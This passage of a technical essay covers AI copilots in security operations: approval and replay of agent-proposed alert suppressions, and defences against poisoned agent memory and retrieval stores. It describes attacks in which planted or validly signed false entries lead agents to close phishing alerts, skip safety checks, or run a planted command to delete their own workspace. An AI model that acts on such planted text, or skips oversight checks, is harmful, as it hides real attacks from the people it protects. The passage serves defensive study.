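1. The agent finds that analysts keep closing alerts about mail from hrtools.com. It proposes a rule to hide them, and attaches the cases and the analysts' original comments.
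2. Automated checks validate the syntax and scope. They reject a rule that names no exact domain, covers mailboxes outside human resources, has no owner or lasts longer than 90 days.
3. A replay applies the rule to past alerts and counts what it would have hidden, including known attacks.
4. The named owner confirms the domain and the contract's end date with the purchasing department, then approves or rejects the rule.
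5. The rule expires after 90 days unless the owner renews it.

Reviewers need to see the original comments because the agent has to interpret them. In the runbook's example, an analyst writes that a rule about remote-access tools should exclude events where the hostname is *not* a certain desktop. Taken literally, this would hide the rule's alerts from every other computer in the company. The agent's version excludes one tool, for one user, on that desktop, which is presumably what the analyst meant. A reviewer who saw only the new rule would not know that it differs from the comment.

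The table shows a replay with constructed numbers. It compares three versions of the vendor rule on 90 days of alerts.

| Hide the alert if | Alerts hidden | An analyst found them harmless | Only the agent found them harmless | Confirmed phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subject mentions a course or training | 212 | 163 | 40 | 9 |
| The sender's domain is hrtools.com | 143 | 117 | 25 | 1 |
| The sender's domain is hrtools.com and every link leads there | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

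The first version is clearly too broad. The second would have hidden one real attack, in which a criminal took over a vendor employee's mailbox and sent a link to a fake login page on another site. The third would have left that email visible.

The fourth column is weak evidence. If the agent used the hrtools.com lesson when it closed those 20 alerts, their verdicts can't independently confirm that the lesson is right. That leaves 100 alerts that a person checked. When none of *n* independent cases is bad, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate *p* is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 alerts. The third version hides about 40 alerts a month, so the replay can't rule out that about one of them would be a phishing email.

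A replay can also miss attacks older than the period it covers. Google Cloud's *Manage rule exclusions* says that the console tests an exclusion against the last 30 days of detections. If the attack through the vendor's mailbox happened 70 days ago, a 30-day replay would miss it. The detection history will also lack any alerts that an earlier suppression prevented, so replaying the original logs is safer where the SOC still has them. The runbook's sample pipeline passes the replay the number of changed files instead of the name of a rule, so a SOC that copied it unchanged might not be testing the proposed rule.

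A replay cannot include events that have not happened yet, such as the sale of hrtools.com, but the SOC can cover some of these cases with invented emails. The third version correctly hides a genuine invitation and leaves one from hrtools-courses.com visible, but it also hides an email that links to a fake login page on hrtools.com itself. Adding a condition to exclude login pages might not help, because a genuine course site probably asks employees to log in too. The owner could then reasonably reject the suppression and keep the lesson, which at least lets the agent look at the page.

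A lesson needs a different kind of replay because it influences a verdict without determining it. The SOC can run the copilot on the same past alerts with and without the lesson and compare the verdicts. It should also run the copilot twice without the lesson, since a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose 6 of 300 verdicts differ between the two identical runs and 8 differ when the lesson is added. These totals are too close to show much about the lesson's effect, so an analyst would have to read the changed cases, starting with those that went from malicious to harmless.

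### Expiry and renewal

An expiry date limits how long a suppression can stay in force after the facts behind it change. With a 90-day limit, a criminal who bought hrtools.com the day after the suppression was renewed would still have nearly three months before it expired, so the SOC should also withdraw the rule when the domain's registration or the vendor's contract changes.

Google Cloud has no expiry setting for exclusions. The suggested workaround is a condition that matches only events before a certain time, but it may not display properly in the window for editing exclusions, where a reviewer could miss it. The runbook's checklist includes an expiry date for temporary exclusions, but only one of the runbook's three example use cases has one. The checklist also includes a warning against excluding entire subnets, but another example excludes a block of 65,536 addresses in a development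 environment. An automated check would enforce these requirements more reliably than a checklist.

While a suppression rule is active, nobody examines the alerts it hides, so when it comes up for renewal after 90 days, there are no new verdicts to base the decision on. The SOC can collect verdicts by leaving a random share of matching alerts visible. SAS's *The need for AI safeguards with human in the loop systems* (2025) describes a similar control, in which a person checks randomly selected runs of an AI system.

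If one matching alert in ten stays visible, analysts would see about four a month under the third version of the vendor rule. A phishing campaign that triggers *k* matching alerts would have a 1 − 0.9ᵏ chance of producing at least one visible alert, which is 96% for 30 alerts but only 27% for three. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover a large campaign, but it would probably miss an attack on a few selected employees.

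### Who has to approve

Vendors have documented several AI tools that write or change detection rules, including those described in Google Cloud's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent*, Panther's *Detection Engine*, and Mitiga's *Automated detection engineering FORGE*, as well as the assistants from Elastic and Splunk. In all five, a person has to act before the rule takes effect.

| Source | What the AI does | What a person does |
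|---|---|---|
| Elastic | Drafts or edits a rule in a chat | Applies the change to the rule form |
| Google Cloud | Drafts a rule but does not upload it | Reviews the text and creates the rule by hand |
| Splunk | Suggests changes, but cannot save, test or switch on a detection | Approves or rejects the suggestions |
| Panther | Traces a false positive to its rule and opens a pull request with tests | Reviews and approves the request |
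| Mitiga | Opens a pull request after a separate agent has challenged the rule | Reviews and merges the request |

None of these sources describes two-person approval as the default. With the Elastic, Google and Splunk assistants, the person who requests a change can also accept it. Google's guide to exclusions describes creating and applying an exclusion through two requests to the system, with no approval step in between. Sigma is only a rule format, which converts to several vendors' query languages, so the team that hosts the rules decides who approves them.

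CraftedSignal's *Approvals* describes an optional policy that requires signatures from several different people and blocks authors from approving their own changes where separation of duties applies. Reviewers see the old and new queries, the test results and the projected number of alerts per day. The community runbook names three approvers, including a security architect for high-risk changes, but its sample pipeline deploys whatever reaches the main version without checking that any of them approved it.

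An agent's pull request can also satisfy a two-person rule with only one human involved. According to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, the company designed pull requests in 2008 to require approval from another developer. Today a repository enforces this only if an administrator turns the requirement on. If the agent opens the request under its own account, it counts as the author, and the analyst whose comment prompted the change counts as the other developer. An intruder with that analyst's account could write the comment, wait for the agent's pull request and approve it. The SOC should therefore treat the analyst as an author and require someone else to approve.

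### How well people review

The approval step could become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it, or approval fatigue, the loss of attention from handling many similar requests. The product documentation above gives no figures for how often reviewers approve a harmful suppression.

Panther reports that Docker reduced false positives by 85% with its tuning loop, but not whether the tuned rules missed more attacks. *Tuning, Coverage & Continuous Improvement*, part of a maturity model for AI in detection work, calls this risk "tuning to silence", in which a rule becomes so narrow that it rarely fires.

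A second approver may help less than expected if both people read the same persuasive explanation from the agent. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of harmful proposals. If their mistakes were independent, only 4% would get past both. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses are proposals so convincing that everyone approves them. Those make up 10% of all harmful proposals, and each reviewer misses one in nine of the rest. If those remaining mistakes are independent, 10% + 90% × (1/9)², or about 11%, of harmful proposals get past both.

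Two reviewers are less likely to make the same mistakes if they work from different evidence. One could examine a sample of the hidden alerts and record a verdict before reading the agent's explanation, while the other checks the vendor's details with the purchasing department. Smaller changes are also easier to review, and the runbook allows one rule change per commit. GitHub's *The executive's guide* warns that AI makes it easy to write pull requests too large to review effectively, and that tests are necessary but not sufficient.

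A SOC can measure how often its reviewers catch harmful suppressions by occasionally submitting one that the deployment program will refuse to install. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. Even this rough estimate would show whether reviewers are catching most bad changes.

### Changes that can skip review

When people review every change, attention given to a corrected tag leaves less for suppressions. SAS describes asking for human review only when a case crosses a risk threshold. The highest level in *The Maturity Matrix*, from the same maturity model, goes further by having agents tune rules continuously and requiring pull requests to pass validation that includes a test against the full history of logs.

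Whether a change needs human review should depend more on whether it could hide alerts than on its size. A change that can only leave more alerts visible, such as shortening a suppression's expiry, can usually be applied after automated tests. So can a corrected description, provided the copilot doesn't read it. Quarantining a lesson is safe only if the lesson tells the copilot to dismiss alerts, since quarantining a warning about a lookalike domain would remove a protection. A person should review any change that hides alerts, however narrow it is. A program should decide which changes need review based on the fields that changed, because an agent misled by a case comment could label its own proposal low-risk.

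Even changes that add alerts need a limit on volume, or an attacker could use them to hide a real attack among the extra alerts. Narrow suppressions can also hide a lot when combined. Ayenson suggests in *Agentic Frameworks* that an agent could look for trends in existing exclusions and recommend similar ones for other rules, which an engineer "might review and approve". An error in one exclusion could then spread to many rules. The assistant may also lack the context to notice this, since Elastic says that its chat agent does not retrieve a rule's exception lists. The replay should therefore include every active suppression along with the proposed one, so that the owner sees how much they hide together.

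## Why an authorised writer can still store a falsehood

Review and signing both depend on the judgement of whoever approves an entry. Suppose the analyst who wrote the hrtools.com lesson gets an email, apparently from the training vendor, announcing a move to hrtools-courses.com. The analyst updates the lesson, a colleague approves the change and the feedback form signs it. If a criminal sent the email, the store now holds a false lesson with a valid signature.

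### From authenticity to truth

The argument has three steps.

1. A valid signature shows that somebody used a particular key to approve these exact bytes.
2. The key's holder may be mistaken or deceived, or an attacker may control the key.
3. A false statement can therefore carry a valid signature, so the signature does not show that the content is true.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove that an authorised writer can still store a falsehood by comparing two possible worlds. In one, the vendor has moved to hrtools-courses.com. In the other, a criminal owns that domain and has fooled the analyst. The analyst signs the same sentence with the same key in both worlds, so a verifier receives identical input, must give the same answer, and is wrong in one of them. Stronger cryptography would not help, because the two worlds differ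 only in facts outside the signed bytes. *MutMem* (2026), a scheme for authorising changes to agent memory, acknowledges this by listing "Integrity is not truth" as its first limitation.

Attackers have already exploited this gap in software publishing. In May 2026 an attacker planted code in a cache used by the release process for TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. When the process loaded the cache, the code took the process's identity token from memory and used it to publish 84 malicious packages. According to SLSA (2026), a framework for software provenance, the packages' signed attestations were valid and named the correct repository and workflow. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that in June an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 more packages. Their provenance was also valid because the named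 pipeline had built them.

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, states the argument formally for RAG. Let ASR be the attack success rate. For any defence that checks signatures but not content, there is an insider *A* with signing credentials for whom

ASR(*A*, signature check only) = ASR(*A*, no defence).

An insider can change a value and sign the altered document, and the verifier will accept it. The check still blocks outsiders. This proof assumes that one key is enough, so it does not cover changes that need two editors' signatures.

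### A signed pack of false answers

In their October study of signed knowledge packs, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured the effect of validly signing false content. They chose 30 questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had answered correctly from a pack of 950 passages. For each question, they wrote five short passages that restated it and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the pack and signed it as a new version with the publisher's current key.

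The study's simple verifier and its stricter one both accepted the pack because it was new, unexpired, compatible and correctly signed.

| Outcome on the 30 questions | Original pack | Poisoned pack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 30 | 0 |
| The attacker's answer | 0 | 14 |
| No answer | 0 | 15 |
| Another wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

On average, the false passages filled 2.9 of the three places in the model's prompt. Three checks on the answers together reduced the attacker's successes only from 14 to 13. The first makes the system abstain if the best passage is not similar enough to the question, but passages that restate the question score very highly. The second uses a language model to test whether the passages support the answer, and the false passages did support the false answers. The third searches the passages for the answer's exact wording.

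The attack was large, increasing the number of passages by about 16%, so the experiment doesn't show how little poisoned text would be enough. A curator might also have noticed such repetitive text.

The system abstained on 15 questions and answered none correctly, so the 47% attack success rate understates how often it failed. In a SOC, an abstention would probably leave the alert open and add to the analysts' work. A low attack success rate can hide the same problem in a defended system. In the LightRAG thesis by He, every set of defences that checked answers against their cited evidence refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned queries. This kept the attack success rate low, but in the main experiment the check never identified a contradiction and only reported that it could not confirm the answer.

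### Numbers that embeddings barely register

Some defences look for poisoned entries by comparing embeddings. Patil shows why this fails when an insider changes only a number. In one test, raising a US tax deduction in a passage from $22,500 to $72,500 left its embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.99983 to the original, an angle of about one degree. A copilot would therefore retrieve the false version for almost the same questions as the true one.

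Patil tested 174 such changes in 12 passages with two embedding models. The average similarity was 0.9989 for one model and 0.9979 for the other, and a $50,000 change moved the embedding no more than a $1 change did. A detector that flagged any shift above 0.05 caught none of the changes.

Patil also proves that if a model averages the representations of *n* tokens (words or parts of words) and the number occupies *t* of them, changing the number moves the average by at most (*t*/*n*)*B*, where *B* is the largest change in any one token's representation. The proof assumes that the other tokens' representations stay the same, but in most current models each token's representation depends on its neighbours, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

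Independent results support this. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number. The models ranked the right answer first 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Comparing a claim with other sources

RAGShield's remedy is to extract each number and compare it directly with what other documents report. A claim has the form (*e*, *a*, *v*, *u*): an entity, a qualifier, a value and a unit. For example, "the standard deduction for single filers is $15,500" becomes (standard deduction, single filer, 15,500, US dollars). A program finds the parts with fixed text patterns and then checks the claim:

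1. It looks in a registry for claims with the same entity, qualifier and unit. If there are none, it tries looser matches.
2. It discards matches from the source it is checking.
3. If fewer than two other matches remain, it marks the claim as suspicious if they disagree with it and as unverified otherwise.
4. With two or more, it computes κ, the share that agree with the claim. Above 0.8 the claim counts as verified, at 0 it is suspicious, and in between it is disputed.

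If three other documents give the deduction as $15,000, κ is 0 and the system blocks the passage with $15,500.

The main test used 2,742 passages from five publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Patil took 86 kinds of claim that appeared in at least two places and altered each in five ways: adding $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, or cutting the value by about 3% to imitate last year's figure. None of the 430 resulting attacks got past RAGShield, but 351 (82%) got past a check that used only embeddings.

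The test favoured RAGShield because the test altered only claims that had another copy in the registry. It left out the other 113 of the 199 kinds of claim, which had no second source. The test for false alarms used 100 general passages that contained no government figures, so the comparison with the registry never ran. The results therefore do not show how often RAGShield would block a genuine update.

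Patil also tried to evade the system, which missed 43 of 139 attempts. These gave the amount in words, in a form such as "$15.5K", or as a percentage of an earlier figure, and in every case the program had failed to extract the number. Patil argues that a model may also find such wording harder to use, but current models can presumably read "$15.5K".

### From tax amounts to security indicators

RAGShield's patterns fit tax and benefit documents. Patil expects the method to suit other fields where several sources report the same values and those values change on a predictable schedule. Security data often meets neither condition. A SOC would have to replace both the patterns and the rule for deciding whether two values agree.

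| Value | When two values agree | What else the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tax amount | The difference is within a small tolerance | A calendar of annual changes |
| IP address | They are identical, or one lies within the other's range | The dates of use, because providers reassign addresses |
| File hash | Every character matches | The hash algorithm, because one file has different MD5 and SHA-256 values |
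| Version number | Each part matches | The product and release series |

RAGShield's loosest search accepts values within 15% of each other, which makes no sense for IP addresses, since neighbouring addresses can belong to unrelated customers. Version numbers need their own ordering, because 2.5.9 comes before 2.5.21, but a decimal comparison would put .9 after .21. Two sources can also list different fixed versions and both be right, as with the Milvus flaw fixed in both 2.5.21 and 2.6.5.

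The registry's key determines whether it can detect a conflict. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) stores each indicator under its feed, type and value, and treats the number of feeds that list it as corroboration. This works for counting agreement, but if one source gives hrtools.com as the training vendor's domain and another gives hrtools-courses.com, the two are stored under different keys because the key includes the value. To find the contradiction, the SOC would have to store both under "training vendor, sender domain".

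The single-source rule in step 3 also makes the genuine domain look suspicious if the false one reaches the registry first. A SOC should therefore send such conflicts to a person instead of keeping whichever value came first.

### Sources with a shared origin

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if each obtained the fact separately. A test by the antivirus company Kaspersky, described in *On the way to better testing* in its own publication Securelist, shows that sources can agree without doing so. Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many companies' products. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies also detected the ten files. The article acknowledges that aggressive detection rules may explain some of these results. WeLiveSecurity (2010), published by the rival company ESET,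 reports that several vendors detected only one or two of the files.

The test is 16 years old, but *ClarAVy* (2025), which describes a tool that assigns malware to families, notes that some antivirus products still share an owner, license the same engine or copy each other's results. The tool counts related products as one vote when they give the same label. A SOC could do the same with threat feeds if it knows which ones copy each other.

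Alpay and Alpay suggest counting stored records in a similar way, by tracing each one back to the original records it came from, so that five summaries of one email still count as one source. They caution that separate originals can also be related, as when a criminal sends one forged announcement to two departments.

RAGShield defines independence more loosely, requiring different publication channels but not different origins. All five publications in its main test came from the IRS. Comparing them can reveal that someone altered one document after publication, but an error in the agency's original figure could appear in all five.

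Another weakness of checking an answer against the same store is that the extra evidence can also be poisoned. *ShieldRAG* (2026) has this weakness even though its search for extra evidence leaves out the documents that suggested the candidate answers. Two of the three checks in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recover the right answer only while poisoned passages are a minority of those retrieved. In the signed-pack experiment, nearly all the retrieved passages were poisoned, so a majority vote would have chosen the false answer.

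### Facts with no second source

Security teams depend on new facts, which often have only one source. *TIBlender* (2026) collects signs of attacks from social media. Over 31 days, it compared 4,914 domains and web addresses with PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, and 95.4% were not listed. PhishTank could not confirm those indicators, although their absence doesn't show whether they are right or wrong. Paid sources may not help much. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites earlier research that found that two leading vendors' feeds on the same threat actors overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0%.

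A SOC that admitted only facts with two sources would reject much of its most useful intelligence. It could instead admit unconfirmed entries and rank them lower. Karunanidhi tested a ranking that favoured trusted sources and found that any weight large enough to stop an attacker who can tailor text to a query also excluded genuine entries from untrusted sources. The ranking then excluded every entry needed to answer 120 questions, and accuracy fell to about 4%.

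For a consequential change, such as one to a vendor's domain, the analyst can get a second source by calling the vendor on the number in the signed contract. The call takes a few minutes, and the person who sent the email doesn't control the answer. Checking thousands of new IP addresses a day this way would be far too slow.

### Checking that a step really ran

Some claims are about the agent's own past actions, and a program can check them without consulting another document. Suppose an attacker plants the note "The links in this training email have already been checked." A triage agent that believes the note may skip the check and close the alert. Such notes contain no command, and a compromised plugin with permission to write to memory can store them with valid signatures.

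Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, keep a separate log of the safety steps that the agent has actually performed. Only the trusted code that carries out actions can write to it, and a chain of keyed hashes makes tampering detectable. When the agent proposes to skip a step *S* for a subject *x*, a program runs the grounding check:

1. It verifies the whole chain and refuses the skip if any value is wrong.
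2. It looks for an event in which *S* ran for *x*.
3. If it finds one, it allows the skip. Otherwise it performs *S*.

The check ignores the wording of the note, so rephrasing the note gains the attacker nothing.

Rahman and Kim compared this system, PoEM, with other defences in three tasks, each with a required step: validating the source before adding a medical record, verifying the claim before answering a question, and confirming with the user before completing a purchase. The attack succeeded if an agent that normally performed the step skipped it after reading forged notes. Reworded versions of the notes avoided the phrases that SENTINEL, a filter for such forgeries, searches for.

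| Defence | Obvious forgeries that succeeded | Reworded forgeries, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Reworded forgeries, Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99–100% | 44% | 99–100% |
| SENTINEL | 0% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
| Anomaly detection | 78% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signatures | 100% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Always perform the step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

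Signatures made practically no difference, as Patil's proposition predicts for an attacker who is an authorised writer. Anomaly detection did little better against reworded notes, because forged and genuine notes had almost the same range of familiarity scores. Rahman and Kim measured familiarity by shared words, so a better detector might separate forged notes from genuine ones more clearly.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool. PoEM's zero would probably hold for them too, because the program is designed to perform the step if no event exists. The more informative result is that PoEM preserved nearly all the legitimate skips. A simplified version that ignored the subject and didn't verify the chain failed when the attacker forged a log entry or relied on a genuine check of something else.

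Rahman and Kim state three main limits:

- PoEM protects only the decisions that someone has connected to it.
- A logged step counts indefinitely. If the agent checked hrtools.com in March, it could still skip the check after a criminal bought the domain in September, unless the SOC made events expire.
- The guarantee fails if an attacker obtains the log's key or can trigger the genuine action.

A security copilot would also need a more detailed log than PoEM's, whose events record the action and its subject but not the result. An event showing that the agent opened a link doesn't show that the page was harmless. A SOC should therefore also log the result, and record the subject as the exact link in a particular email, since one domain can host both a course page and a fake login page.

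Many claims leave no such record. No action by the agent could establish that hrtools.com belongs to the training vendor, or that a server's odd traffic at night is normal. PoEM can still limit the harm because it checks the decision, not the note. In a further test, it blocked every forgery that contained a judgement, such as a claim that a source was exempt from validation. A SOC could likewise stop the copilot from closing a phishing alert until the log shows that it has opened every link in the email. The copilot would then have to look at the fake login page, but a false lesson could still lead it to treat the page as genuine.

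### What signatures still buy

Signatures make an attack harder, even though they cannot establish truth. An outsider who gets into the database still has to deceive a signer or take over a key to add a lesson. According to SLSA, provenance in software publishing stops attackers who register an impostor package, because they cannot produce provenance from the genuine source.

The SOC can also use a signature to identify whose key approved a false lesson, and so whom to ask and which other entries to examine. Someone else may have used the key, so activity around the signing can be useful evidence. Both TanStack release runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and according to SLSA, an alert for packages published by a failed run could have revealed the attack within minutes. A SOC could similarly raise an alert when an analyst's key is used to sign a lesson while the analyst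 has no case open.

Revoking a stolen key stops it from approving anything more, but *MutMem* acknowledges that the thief can use the key until it is revoked. Revocation is the wrong remedy when an analyst was deceived, because the analyst's key has not been compromised and other lessons signed with it may be true. The SOC has to find and withdraw the false lesson instead.

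## Tracing and undoing a poisoned entry

A SOC may discover a false lesson only through the damage it does. Suppose an employee reports a stolen password, and an analyst finds that three weeks earlier the copilot had closed the alert about the phishing email from hrtools-courses.com as a false alarm. Starting from this one wrong verdict, the SOC has to find the entry behind it, the entry's writer, and everything else the entry affected.

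The SOC can attribute a bad answer to a stored entry by inference, testing which texts could have produced it, or by recorded lineage, looking up what the copilot actually read. Lineage links each entry to its sources and to everything later derived from it. With either method, the SOC should quarantine suspect entries instead of deleting them, because it may need them to reproduce the error.

### Inferring which entry caused the answer

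Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics. It starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported, and needs no access to the model's internals:

1. It retrieves the *K* entries that best match the question.
2. It shows a language model the question, the wrong answer and one entry at a time, and asks whether the entry pushes towards that answer, true or not.
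3. It removes the entries that the model flags and retrieves again.
4. It stops once *K* entries have passed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three question sets and three attacks, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97% to nearly 100% of the texts correctly and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. After the removal, the system runs the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they attribute it to the model itself. They acknowledge that the method can't trace attacks meant to produce random wrong answers instead of a particular one.

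*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a later system built by several of the same researchers. RAGOrigin takes the same two inputs but scores the entries instead of asking a model for a verdict on each.

1. It ranks the store by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups of *K*.
2. It answers the question from each group in turn, and stops when only half of the groups tested so far have reproduced the wrong answer. If *K* is 5 and only the first group reproduces it, the search stops after two groups, with ten candidates.
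3. It gives each candidate *u* three scores. ES(*u*) is the similarity of its embedding to the question's. SC(*u*) measures how well a small model predicts the question's words from the text. GC(*u*) measures how well that model predicts the wrong answer from the text and the question.
4. It puts the scores on a common scale, by subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and averages them: RS(*u*) = (ES(*u*) + SC(*u*) + GC(*u*)) / 3.
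5. It splits the candidates into two clusters by RS and labels the higher cluster as poisoned.

The main tests used stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts and nine attacks, with 100 wrong answers for each attack. The table compares the two systems on two of the five question sets.

| Aim of the attack | Poisoned texts missed, RAGForensics | Poisoned texts missed, RAGOrigin | Attack success after removal, RAGForensics | Attack success after removal, RAGOrigin |
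|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen wrong answer (five attacks) | 0–1% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| A refusal to answer (four attacks) | 54–87% | 0% | 56–93% | 0% |

RAGForensics fails in the second row because the poisoned texts contain instructions that mislead the model judging them. RAGOrigin also withstood three attacks designed to evade it. It took about two seconds to trace each wrong answer on a machine with eight GPUs. A version that examined only the top *K* texts, without the wider search in step 2, missed up to 80% of the poisoned texts.

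Both systems will probably flag more honest entries in alert triage than they did in these tests. Hardly any honest text supports a test answer such as "Tim Cook runs OpenAI". In triage, however, "false alarm" is one of only two or three possible verdicts, and dozens of true lessons support it. A genuine lesson that human resources receives many course invitations also makes that verdict more likely, so either system could flag it.

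Two later systems address other limits. TRACE (*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, 2026) searches the documents themselves for the planted answer, so it can run before anyone reports an error. It detected poison better than RAGForensics and took less time per question. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces the error to a span of characters within an entry by masking parts of the text and rerunning the model. A SOC could then remove a false domain from a runbook and keep the rest.

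### MemAudit and its limits

For agent memory, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine replay with a search for contradictions. For each retrieved memory *m*, the system removes *m*, runs the agent again and computes

influence(*m*) = harm(original output) − harm(output without *m*).

It also gives each memory an anomaly score, which is higher if the memory contradicts others on similar subjects. The final ranking weights influence at 0.6 and anomaly at 0.4. The auditor leaves the store unchanged until it has scored every harmful event, so an early deletion can't distort later scores.

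Tan and colleagues tested it against MINJA, the attack that plants memories through ordinary queries. Removing the top-ranked memories cut the attack's success rate from 50–83% to zero in five of six tests. In the sixth, where DeepSeek answered questions, the success rate was 10% in the main results but 0% in a later comparison at the same level of poisoning. With either signal alone, the attack still succeeded 28% to 50% of the time.

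These results depend on favourable conditions. With the influence weight at 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, 19% to 40% of attacks still succeeded, and a SOC would not know the best weight in advance. The harm score was also unusually precise because it checked for the attack's own answer codes or the exact product the attacker wanted sold, whereas a SOC has only a verdict that looks wrong.

The method fails when poisoned memories support each other. Suppose the agent has saved a summary that repeats the false lesson. If the auditor removes only the lesson, the agent may retrieve the summary and reach the same verdict, so the auditor measures the lesson's influence as zero. When about a quarter of the memory was poisoned, 40% to 87% of attacks succeeded after the audit. Tan and colleagues suggest that rollback may be more appropriate at that point.

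Gao and colleagues avoid this in auditing their benchmark, *MemPoison*, by treating all records derived from one bad write as a single unit. They know which write was bad because they planted it. A SOC can group records this way only if it has logged what each record was derived from.

### Looking it up instead

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) traces an incident through recorded links. An attacker gave an agent a command to delete its own workspace, disguised as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the command and ran it in a later session. The audit starts from that tool call, finds the same command in a retrieved memory, and follows the memory back to the outside input that introduced it.

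Lineage records show what the agent read, but not which of those texts changed its answer. If the prompt contained five entries, any of them could have changed the answer, but replay can test those five instead of the whole store. The records also miss anything that passed through a person, such as a note an analyst retyped.

The entry's signature or log record identifies its writer. If an attacker had taken over the writer's account, the SOC should examine everything the account has written since the takeover. If a forged email deceived the analyst who wrote the entry, the SOC should instead search for other entries based on that email, because it may have deceived colleagues too. If a connector copied the entry from a page or ticket, the SOC has to find the author of the original.

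### The affected set

In a lineage graph, an arrow runs from *u* to *v* if *u* was an input to *v*. The nodes include entries, rules and verdicts. The affected set of an entry *e* is everything reachable from it:

*A*(*e*) = {*e*} ∪ {*v* : the graph has a path from *e* to *v*}.

When several entries are bad, the SOC takes the union of their sets. If *v* is in the set for *e*, then *e* may have influenced *v*, but *v* is not necessarily wrong.

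Suppose the false lesson states that mail from hrtools-courses.com comes from the training vendor. In three weeks, it has the following effects:

- The copilot retrieves the lesson and closes 12 alerts.
- A summarising agent repeats the claim in three summaries, and the copilot closes nine more alerts after retrieving a summary but not the lesson.
- A tuning agent cites one of the summaries in proposing a suppression rule. A reviewer approves the rule, which closes another 19 alerts.

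The affected set has 45 members: one lesson, three summaries, one rule and 40 closed alerts. Deleting only the lesson leaves the summaries able to mislead the copilot, the rule hiding new alerts, and the 40 alerts closed.

How much of this the SOC can find depends on what it recorded:

| Records available | Members found |
|---|---|
| The lesson only | 1 |
| Also the entries in each prompt | 13 |
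| Also the sources of each summary | 25 |
| Also the sources of each rule and the alerts it matched | 45 |

At write time, the store has to save each entry's ID, version, writer and inputs, and the tuning agent has to do the same for rules. At read time, the copilot has to log the alert, the exact text and version of every entry in the prompt, the model and settings, and the verdict. Cui and Liu assume a similar trace, including chunk boundaries. Without such a trace, an auditor can rerun the retrieval, but the result is reliable only if the store keeps old versions.

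As under the low-water-mark rule, everything a summariser could see should count as its input, so removing one bad entry erases more derived material when each summary covers more text. LinEra is a scheme that makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. Lin and colleagues report that forgetting 1% of conversation turns under LinEra erased 73% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time.

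### Choosing what to roll back

Suppose also that the deceived analyst has signed 30 lessons, 29 of them true, and that the store has gained 200 entries since just before the false lesson was added. Four of those entries are the false lesson and the three summaries, and the other 196 are sound.

| Choice | Legitimate knowledge lost | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the lesson | None, unless part of it was true | Three summaries and the rule |
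| Remove the affected entries and rule | True statements in the three summaries | Nothing that the lineage recorded |
| Revoke the writer and remove all 30 lessons | 29 true lessons | Three summaries and the rule, which agents wrote |
| Restore a snapshot from before the lesson | 196 sound entries | The rule, if another system holds it |
| Rebuild from signed texts | Agents' notes that have no signed copy | The lesson, whose signature is valid, and any signed summaries |

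None of these choices reopens an alert.

Removing the affected entries fits this case best. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues on agents that learn new skills from old ones, deleting the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Deleting all the skills derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it. After removing the entries, the SOC can rerun the summariser on the remaining sources to restore the true statements. A published repair method similarly keeps what has independent support and redoes only the affected steps, but some faults came back afterwards.

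Revoking a writer makes sense when an attacker controlled the account, but it will be slow in any product that lets administrators reject feedback only one item at a time. Restoring a snapshot suits a store that has too many poisoned entries to separate out, or one without lineage. It also brings back anything the SOC has deleted since the snapshot, such as a lesson it had found to be false or an employee's personal data. Lin and colleagues therefore define a correct rollback as the old state with the current deletions and access rules applied. A rebuild keeps a false text that was signed unless the SOC first removes it from the list of approved texts.

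### Where deletion does not reach

The source of a poisoned entry may still exist. If the false claim came from a wiki page, the connector will copy it back at the next run, so the SOC has to correct the page before removing the entry.

An agent in a long-running session may also keep a copy of the lesson in its current summary, its plan or a cache after the SOC deletes it from the store. The simplest remedy is to restart the session and clear any cached answers that used the entry. Some systems also save the model's internal state to avoid processing the same text twice. According to Lin and colleagues, a saved state carries information from the context in which it was built, so a model that reuses it can make different decisions than it would after reading the same visible text afresh. The SOC therefore has to discard these states too.

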